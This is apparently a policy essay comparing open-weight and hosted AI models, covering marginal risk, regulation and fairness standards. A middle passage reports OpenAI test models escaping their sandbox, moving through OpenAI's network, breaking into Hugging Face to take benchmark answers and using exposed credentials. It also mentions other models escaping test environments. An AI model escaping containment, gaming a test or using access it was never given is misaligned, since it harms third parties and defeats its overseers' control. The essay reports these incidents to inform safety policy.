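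This episode shows how much power a government has over a hosted model, but it is weak evidence that developers enforce their own frameworks. Anthropic did not think its rules required a withdrawal. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted the Trump administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government had no published standard for deciding when a flaw in a model's safeguards justifies a recall.

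Anthropic has since begun drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability, since other public models could do the same work without it. Anthropic thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible for any model, so governments will face the same decision again.

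### Stolen weights

Stolen weights, like published ones, can be run without any of the safeguards that depend on the server. Meta had chosen to share its first LLaMA model with outside researchers before it leaked in 2023. A company that never plans to share a model may not have tested how dangerous it becomes after hostile fine-tuning, so a stolen model could be less carefully prepared for release than one a company planned to publish.

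Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that broke into an AI vendor's testing system, took the vendor's API keys, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group said it wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, but all of them failed, and it never entered Anthropic's own systems.

This is some evidence that Anthropic's protections work, but only against one group that mostly attacked other companies. It also concerned access to a model, which Anthropic can revoke by cancelling the stolen key. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic would have no way to disable the copy, so a single successful theft could matter more than thousands of blocked attempts. A state intelligence service would also have more time, money and skill than these criminals did.

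### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Developers routinely weaken a model's safeguards when they test it for dangerous abilities, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI ran such a test on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, using a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off the classifiers it uses to block hacking in its public products.

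The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models could only download software packages through an intermediary program, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to escape. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. OpenAI (2026) thinks the models guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. The models broke into Hugging Face's servers and took solutions from its main database.

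*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over the weekend. The company found no sign that the attacker had tampered with its public models or datasets. It discovered the attack within days, with help from language models that sort its security alerts. It has since changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

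According to Fortune (2026), the attack involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The models' actions seem to have been aimed at getting the answers, not causing damage. That is only mildly reassuring, since OpenAI had not intended the models to leave the test environment.

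Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own machines. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any of the stolen credentials in those records outside its systems.

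The safeguards on hosted models had therefore hindered the victim, Hugging Face, while OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack. Hugging Face stressed that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models, but this addressed the problem for only one company, after the attack.

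When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. On 21 July, ten days after the break-in, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It says its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but it doesn't say when. By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had detected the attack and begun to contain it. OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident.

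Control of the servers did help OpenAI afterwards. It shut down and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened its test environments, which slowed its research somewhat, and asked two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done. Nobody outside OpenAI had a downloaded copy of the prototype that they could have used to repeat the experiment.

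Other developers have had similar accidents. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes one involving Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which was then a closed model. An outside testing company had set up the environment for a security test incorrectly, so the model was able to reach the internet, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it began selling access to the model.

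Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. These accidents have little to do with whether a company later publishes the weights. Any developer that follows a safety framework has to test what its model can do without safeguards, so the test needs strong containment.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

A developer can also relax its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The change can reasonably be defended, because a company that stops alone may let less careful competitors overtake it. But Anthropic's control over its servers allowed it to keep the commitment without requiring it to do so.

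After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic newly promised to give US officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before a wide release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are voluntary too, and Anthropic wrote that such rules should become law and apply equally to all developers of frontier models.

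An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine new models before release. The export controls on Fable and Mythos came ten days later, and Forrester thought this made the voluntary system seem mandatory. But a company that cooperates because it fears a sudden ban still doesn't know what standard it has to meet. California's Senate Bill 53 is more predictable, although each company still writes the framework it must follow.

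## When the loss of control adds to risk

Publishing a model's weights adds risk only if people use them to do harm they couldn't have done otherwise. A criminal gains little from downloading the weights if they could have got past a hosted model's filters or already have an equally good model on their own computer. Developers lose control of weights they publish, but how much risk this adds depends on what attackers and defenders could do without the weights.

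### Marginal risk

Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies, such as web search. To estimate it, they first identify a specific threat, the people behind it and their resources. They then describe the risk and defences that would exist without open models before assessing what open models add. Finally, they consider how easily defences could adapt and state every assumption. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

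"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, and reaches opposite results for two threats. It judges the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools for this and a company hosting a model would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's. It judges the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Older tools had already done a lot of damage, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with people who have no technical skill. Some of these models run on a phone, so restricting them is hardly feasible.

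Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on security flaws is now out of date. In early 2024, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself. Their method still works, but someone has to repeat the assessment as models improve.

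### How small increments add up

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, small increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with earlier ones "a slippery slope".

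This is a practical problem because developers use their competitors as a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper points out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. If every developer may match the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for the industry. To prevent this, OpenAI's framework at the time required the company to announce when it relaxed its safeguards in response to a competitor, and to keep them stronger than the competitor's.

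The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. One reader replied with a hypothetical case in which two developers together create an 86.4 per cent chance of catastrophe and a third raises it to 89.3 per cent. The third developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, although nobody should accept the total risk.

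Marginal risk is still worth measuring, because cyberattacks happened before AI and it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) prefers limits on the increase in such risks, as long as the increase is measured in actual harm and not as a percentage. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A developer can use marginal risk to judge what difference its own decision makes, but a regulator also needs to know whether the total risk is tolerable.

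### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much a competitor's release can matter. Suppose people attempt some kind of harm N times in a year. A share s1 of the attempts would succeed with the new model, and a smaller share s0 with the best model already available to download. If the developer hosts the new model, its safeguards block a share b of these people, who then use the older model.

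If the developer publishes the weights, N × s1 attempts succeed. If it hosts the model, the people who get past the safeguards have N × (1 − b) × s1 successes, and the people it blocks have N × b × s0. The difference between publishing and hosting is therefore:

N × b × (s1 − s0)

The table uses invented numbers: 1,000 attempts, a 2 per cent success rate with the new model, and safeguards that block 90 per cent of attackers. In the last column, a competitor has just published a model almost as good as the new one.

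| Successful attempts in a year | Older open model succeeds 0.5% of the time | Competitor's open model succeeds 1.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases nothing | 5 | 18 |
| Developer hosts the new model | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| Developer publishes the weights | 20 | 20 |
| Prevented by hosting instead of publishing | 13.5 | 1.8 |

After the competitor's release, the developer can fairly say that keeping its own weights private would prevent fewer than two successful attacks. But the competitor's release has added 13, so people are much less safe. The same thing can happen gradually. If fifteen open releases each raise the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, successful attacks also rise from 5 to 20, and each developer could correctly calculate that hosting its own model would have prevented less than one attack.

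The formula assumes that everyone blocked by the safeguards knows about the older model and switches to it. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because attackers may not know which model is most dangerous or may have trouble running it. If half of the blocked people give up instead, hosting prevents 9.9 successes after the competitor's release, not 1.8. Williams and colleagues also think a second dangerous model probably adds some risk. An attacker could use one model for the parts of a task that the other does badly, so publishing could do more harm than the formula predicts.

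Another assumption is that publishing doesn't change the number of attempts. A free model that nobody monitors might tempt people who would never risk using a company's service. If it led to 200 extra attempts, publishing would result in 24 successes instead of 20. But some people can't run a large model themselves and would use an outside host with good filters. If such hosts stopped 30 per cent of attackers even after publication, hosting by the developer would prevent 9 successes in the first case instead of 13.5. Nobody has good evidence for the value of b, since companies can't count misuse they don't detect.

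Researchers try to estimate such numbers for real threats. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in specific cases, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, first without AI and then with every attacker making full use of it. The difference measures how much risk AI as a whole adds. Judging a single open release would require estimating the risk with full AI use twice, once with the new model available and once without it.

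The formula also counts every success as equally bad. Fourteen stolen customer databases and fourteen engineered viruses would both appear as 14, so a developer has to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The difference between s1 and s0 depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability and a longer lag for hacking. In October 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, and it matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

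The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got similar results in July with an older model, GLM-5.2. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though UK AISI had fewer of these tests and trusts that comparison less. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. Both sets of measurements predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November.

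*How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train towards a public test, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Z.AI's own results for GLM-5.3 may overstate its ability for the same reason. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on a public test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

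A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what attackers achieve. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models that CAISI reports on completed it in six and seven. But open models can be much cheaper, which lets an attacker try more often. UK AISI estimated that one run of this attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far in each run, but about 70 of its runs cost as much as one with Opus.

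The lag may be shorter in biology, though there is less evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. That was a single test in August 2025, and UK AISI warns against applying its own hacking results to other abilities.

### What a few months can buy

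If a comparable open-weight model appears after four months, hosting prevents harm only during those months. In the worked example, this reduces the number of successful attempts prevented from 13.5 to 4.5, assuming attempts are spread evenly over the year. The value of the delay depends mostly on how defenders use it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that anyone can stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because a task that needs a huge computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. But people can use the best models to see what attackers will soon be able to do, and use the time to prepare.

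Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got a head start through early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla then fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and the engineers' better methods for directing models and filtering out false alarms.

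Six months later, attackers could download a model with a related skill. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Even a few months were valuable, because the fixes that Mozilla delivered to users in that time left attackers with fewer flaws to exploit.

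An open-weight developer can create a short buffer too. Z.AI considered GLM-5.3 so good at hacking that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but far too short for a hospital that must test every update before installing it.

Delay also postpones the benefits of a new model along with the dangers, as the national security publication Lawfare notes. Restricted access helps the companies invited to use the model, but a small firm or a volunteer who maintains important free software may have to wait.

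### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Events in 2026 support the argument in the open letter hosted by NVIDIA that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models. Mozilla was encouraged enough by its experience to write in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

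Mozilla's success is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because Mozilla used a hosted model. It shows that defenders benefit from access, which a closed-model developer can give them without giving it to everyone else. Hugging Face's experience better supports the letter's signatories, because the filters on hosted models had blocked its requests. Wider use of trusted-access programmes would still solve part of that problem.

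Defenders have some natural advantages in cybersecurity. They own the systems, so they can inspect the code, watch for unusual activity and fix flaws before anyone attacks. Kapoor and colleagues expected these advantages to grow as AI made it possible to analyse code and activity quickly. They also assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, which is far from certain for small organisations.

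Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Such work used to require scarce experts. Publishing a fix now gives attackers a useful clue, so an organisation that takes months to update may be worse off even if the software's developer does everything right.

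The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes two opposing views. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because a browser that updates itself protects millions of people at once, but many hospital systems don't update automatically.

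In his post for Anthropic, Amodei warned that biological attackers, using widely available materials, could outpace defenders. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case, a point that is hard to dispute.

Much less evidence supports the other half of his argument, that a model could make the attack quick. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. Models have improved greatly since then. On the laboratory test used for gpt-oss, the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. That is worrying, but answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying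 it out.

Amodei wants to settle such questions by testing models before release. These tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how long a hospital takes to install an update or a government takes to distribute vaccines. A regulator would have to study those delays separately.

In the worked example, publishing the weights leads to 20 successful attacks and hosting the model leads to 6.5, so publishing would have to help defenders stop about two-thirds of the 20 to be the safer choice. After the competitor's release, stopping 9 per cent would be enough. Both figures count only help that defenders couldn't get from a hosted model. In cybersecurity, 9 per cent seems quite possible. In biology, it's hard to see where the help would come from, because the few laboratories that develop vaccines could use a hosted model as vetted customers.

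### Why irreversibility matters separately

Every number in these calculations could be wrong, and a developer can correct its mistake only if it still controls the model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has an unnoticed dangerous ability that would lead to ten attacks a month, and that the safeguards on the hosted version would stop none of them. On the day of release, the hosted and open-weight versions look equally dangerous, with an expected one attack a month each.

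If someone discovers the ability after two months, the developer can withdraw the hosted model, but the open model stays in use. Over a year, the expected number of attacks is 2 for the hosted model and 12 for the open one. Being able to withdraw a model is therefore valuable even when its other safeguards don't work.

A careful forecast would already include this difference, so it shouldn't be counted again. But even if such a forecast predicts equal harm, perhaps because published weights help defenders more, there is still a reason to prefer hosting, because the forecast covers only the dangers that someone thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for "unknown unknowns". If a model turns out to be more harmful than expected, its developer can respond if the model is hosted, but can't recall weights that have been published.

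Surprises after release are quite likely. Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm a model will eventually cause, because people may fine-tune it further and because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. They recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment. For an open-weight model, a new assessment can be used to warn defenders and guide the next release, but it can't reverse a release that has already happened. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since a model could pass a dangerous threshold before anyone notices.

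Irreversibility also has benefits. UK AISI points out that users can depend on an open-weight model because no company can change or retire it. A scientist can repeat an experiment years later, and a business doesn't have to rebuild its product when a supplier withdraws a model. Being able to withdraw a hosted model also does little to reduce risk if the model's owner refuses to do so, or if an equally dangerous model is already available for download.

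The argument is strongest for models with new abilities and weaker for those that catch up with existing models. By the time an open-weight model matches a hosted one from six months earlier, millions of people may have used the hosted model and revealed many of its dangers. A developer that waits can still choose whether to publish, a choice it loses once the weights are released. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that risks are better understood behind the frontier and that a dangerous open model may be impossible to withdraw, but it objects to a policy of caution that would keep open models permanently behind.

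## What equal treatment of open-weight and hosted models would mean

Amodei wants the same safety tests for open-weight and hosted models, while the signatories of the open letter hosted by NVIDIA want policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. Both can say they are asking for equal treatment. A law can treat developers equally in what it requires of them, how much danger it allows them to create, what it costs them, or how it affects their ability to compete. For a dangerous model, a rule that is equal in one of these ways is often unequal in another.

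### Four standards of fairness

The simplest standard is equal duties, which requires every developer of a comparable model to meet the same obligations, such as running the same tests and publishing the same reports. Officials can check this easily, and a rule that singles out open weights violates the standard.

Equal remaining risk means that every model may pose the same amount of danger after its safeguards have done their work. Suppose a model without working safeguards would lead to R successful attacks a year, and its safeguards prevent a share b of them. The regulator allows the release if the rest is no greater than a limit L:

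R × (1 − b) ≤ L

Two equally capable models have the same R. But if one is hosted and the other is open-weight, their values of b can differ enough that only the hosted model meets the limit.

Equal burden concerns how hard a rule is on those it affects. A test that costs $2 million takes up 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 2 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of Amodei's proposals more easily than a small open-source team. Some burdens aren't financial. A law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to protect privileged documents would get little use from the model if the developer were only allowed to host it.

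Competitive neutrality means that a rule may favor one kind of developer over another only as far as safety requires. A rule is unfair if another one would make people equally safe and do less damage to competition. Axios reports that critics such as Sacks fear rules that entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. That effect alone doesn't make a rule unfair, since any effective safety rule keeps some products off the market.

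These standards conflict. If the law imposes only duties that every developer can perform, such as testing before release, a hosted model will usually be less dangerous than an equally capable open-weight model, because the hosted model's developer can add filters and monitoring. To reduce the open-weight model's risk to the same level, the regulator has to require more of its developer, perhaps to filter the training data or delay releasing the weights, and that developer then carries a heavier burden. Exempting small companies lightens their burden and helps competition, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

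Most of the conflict does not arise for a model with little dangerous ability. If R is below L, the model meets the limit even when b is zero, so its developer can publish the weights without extra precautions.

### Three models under four duties

Suppose three companies finish equally capable models, each of which would lead to 20 successful attacks a year without working safeguards. The regulator allows at most five. All the numbers in this example are invented.

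- The hosted model stays on its developer's servers, where safeguards stop 90 per cent of the attacks. Two succeed.
- The download-only model has public weights, and nobody offers it as a service. Attackers remove its refusals, and all 20 attacks succeed.
- The outside-hosted model also has public weights, but most people use it through a cloud company with good filters. Attackers who can run a private copy avoid the cloud company. The other 30 per cent can't, and the filters stop them, which leaves 14 attacks.

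The table applies four duties to these models. None of the duties mentions open weights.

| Duty | Hosted | Download-only | Outside-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply | Can comply |
| The developer must monitor how people use the model | Can comply | Cannot comply | Cannot comply, though the host could |
| The developer must be able to withdraw the model | Can comply | Cannot comply | Cannot comply, though the host can stop its service |
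| The model may lead to no more than five attacks a year | Passes with 2 | Fails with 20 | Fails with 14 |

All three developers can fulfil the testing duty, but the regulator still has to specify what they must test. If it requires open-weight developers to test copies of their models fine-tuned for harm, the duty will cost those developers more, even though it has the same name for everyone.

The outside host might have to test the model too. Under a draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a policy writer, anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model is the developer of the modified version. A host would therefore count as a developer if it trained the model further, but not if it ran the published file unchanged. A hobbyist who removed the model's refusals would also count as a developer.

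The monitoring duty rules out every open-weight model, whether it could design a virus or is a small model that only translates recipes. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) criticises monitoring requirements and broad liability rules for burdening open-weight developers disproportionately and so implicitly favouring closed models.

A regulator could instead require anyone who runs a model as a service for others to monitor it. The hosted model's developer and the outside host would then have the same duty, and the developer of the download-only model would have none. This would divide duties more fairly, but it wouldn't lower the risk from private copies. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* recommends a similar change for watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. People can often remove a watermarking mechanism from an open-weight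 model, so the requirement should apply to the finished application.

A duty to withdraw a model has the same defect, and similar rewording would help. All three developers can stop offering a model and ask hosts and libraries to do the same. Doing so ends the attacks made with the hosted model. It also stops new customers for the outside-hosted model and makes copies harder to find, but the 14 attacks by people with private copies could continue.

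Only the limit on attacks distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. It excludes both open-weight models in this example, but their developers could still meet it. If filtering the training data reduced the download-only model's 20 attacks to four, the company could publish the weights without monitoring anyone. The hosted model could also fail if its safeguards stopped only 70 per cent of attacks, because six would then succeed.

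The regulator should also count the risk of theft. If there is a chance p that someone steals the hosted model's weights and spreads them at the start of the year, the expected number of attacks is 2 + 18p. This exceeds five if p is greater than one in six. A closed-model developer with poor security could therefore fail the same test as a company that publishes its weights.

### Judging a model as deployed

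An as-deployed assessment judges a model together with its safeguards. This makes sense for a hosted model, since customers can't use it without them. As Tse and colleagues write, changes in how and where people use a model can significantly alter its risk even if its abilities stay the same.

An open-weight model can be deployed in many places, and good filters on one service are not evidence that a private copy is safe. To estimate the risk of misuse, an evaluator has to examine the version an attacker would choose.

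A single rule could require both kinds of model to be assessed in the most dangerous form that a realistic attacker could obtain. For a hosted model, that means the service after determined attempts to jailbreak it, with some allowance for theft of the weights. For an open-weight model, it means a copy fine-tuned for harm, which is how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The rule would favour hosted models only to the extent that their safeguards work.

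Tse and colleagues would go further and make the tests that trigger action more conservative for open-weight models. They accept higher thresholds for hosted models because built-in safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. Their view carries some weight because several of them work for Z.AI, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, so support for treating the two differently isn't limited to companies that sell only hosted models.

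But Tse and colleagues confine their argument to misuse and accidents. They omit loss of control because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. Equal duties seem right for that danger. MacCarthy applies the same reasoning to Meta's Muse Spark. One version had reached another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned in August to publish a newer one. The plan to publish gave Meta no reason to test the newer version less rigorously.

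### The argument for asymmetric rules

The case for stricter rules on open-weight models needs six premises:

1. Some models can substantially help people who want to cause mass harm.
2. Safeguards on a server prevent part of this harm.
3. Publishing the weights permanently removes much of that protection.
4. Attackers couldn't do the same harm with models that are already available.
5. A regulator can prevent or delay the release.
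6. The harm prevented is greater than the benefits lost.

If all six are true of a model, its developer should meet stricter conditions for publishing the weights than for hosting it.

Critics can argue that current models are not dangerous enough to justify asymmetric rules. Mishcon de Reya considers the public evidence incomplete and thinks the argument for such rules becomes much stronger once models consistently exceed human experts at hacking. Supporters can accept this, because it only means that the rules should apply once models reach a certain level of ability. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei also left it to testing to show whether open models pose more risk.

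Safeguards on servers have often failed, as Anthropic's trouble with fraudulent accounts shows. MacCarthy adds that people can strip safeguards from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. The comparison with open-weight models is loose, since a hosted model's developer has at least a chance to detect and stop both. But a regulator would be unfair to open-weight developers if it gave companies credit for every filter they list without measuring how many attackers each one stops.

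Some protection also remains after the weights are published. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Others may have to use hosts with good filters, at least until someone shares an altered copy. The premise is true, but at first it applies to fewer attackers than "anyone can download it" implies.

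The premise about existing models is weakest just after a competitor has published something equally dangerous. Supporters of asymmetric rules can reply that a fixed limit on total risk should apply anyway.

Critics often say nobody can enforce restrictions on open weights. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. Governments also ban guns and pirated films even though some people break the law.

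Peng's objection is stronger against a ban on using published weights than against a condition for publishing them. An American regulator can act while an American developer still has the only copy of the weights, but it has little power over a Chinese developer before release. MacCarthy concedes that foreign companies and servers are the real problem. A rule that bound only American developers could greatly weaken their position while preventing little harm, which would fail the standard of competitive neutrality. MacCarthy therefore wants cooperation with China, with access to the American market as an incentive.

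The benefits of open weights are hard to compare with the harm. Tse and colleagues mention several that a hosted service can't fully provide, including research on a model's internal workings, independent checks of a developer's claims, and use without a reliable internet connection. They also think open weights spread power beyond a few companies and countries. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei agreed that open weights help somewhat with concentrated power, but said they mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips.

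A regulator doesn't have to settle that question for most models, because they aren't dangerous enough for the earlier premises to apply. For the few that are, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, so that a developer could share a model widely, narrowly or not at all, depending on the evidence. Tiers preserve some of the research benefits but are less useful to a small business that wants a model no supplier can take away.

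All six premises could be true of a model that gives novices new help with biological weapons and whose developer is within the regulator's reach. They are much less likely to be true of a model that is no better at hacking than several others already available for download. The argument therefore supports stricter conditions for particular models, but not for all open-weight models.

### When a developer cannot fulfil a duty

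Many users of open-weight models see regulation as a ban in effect, because it demands things that are impossible for open models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that members considered some legal requirements incompatible with open distribution. Their example was the "kill switch" in SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. No developer can shut down every copy of a model that others have downloaded.

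They are right about the effect, but that doesn't make every such rule unfair. A manufacturer that can't make an aircraft safe isn't allowed to sell it, however hard its engineers have tried. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft. MacCarthy argues that a company should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it makes a business decision to publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated.

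The developer can also usually host the model instead of publishing the weights. It may then easily fulfil a duty that it couldn't fulfil after publishing them. This option is less helpful to a university or start-up with too few chips to serve customers, though it might be able to pay a cloud company to host the model privately.

The comparison with aircraft supports limiting how dangerous a model may be much better than it supports requiring a particular safeguard. A law requiring seat belts on every vehicle would ban motorcycles without any assessment of how dangerous they are, and a law requiring monitoring of every model would do the same to open weights. If a developer can show that its model gives attackers little help even after hostile fine-tuning, the developer's inability to monitor users is no reason to stop the release.

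Drugs are a closer comparison than aircraft because nobody can recall a pill that a patient has swallowed. Regulators therefore demand a lot of evidence before sale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* applies similar reasoning to open weights: because a release is irreversible, everything the developer does beforehand matters more. A regulator could exempt open-weight developers from recall requirements and ask for stronger evidence before release in return.

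If the law waived every duty that becomes impossible once a model's weights are published, companies would have an incentive to publish weights to avoid those duties. They would save the most by publishing the most dangerous models, because those need the most expensive monitoring. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA thought companies were publishing weights partly to make legislation harder, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once a model is out.

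### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for frontier developers, written mainly for the US federal government. They concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic does not mention open-weight models, so their treatment would depend on how a regulator applied the general wording.

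The obligations apply only to companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 calculations to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget would be exempt even if its model were as dangerous as any in the world.

These thresholds probably help open-weight developers. A company that gives away its weights lets other firms earn money from hosting the model, so its own revenue may stay below $500 million for longer than that of a closed-model developer of similar skill. Amodei told Baker that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The thresholds fit that description, but they don't hold all developers to the same level of remaining risk.

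The thresholds are also based on money and computing power, which are imperfect guides to danger. Distillation, for example, could keep a dangerous model below the computing threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities might eventually make sense. Mishcon de Reya considers thresholds with exemptions for small developers the right structure, but doesn't want AI laboratories to be the only ones setting them.

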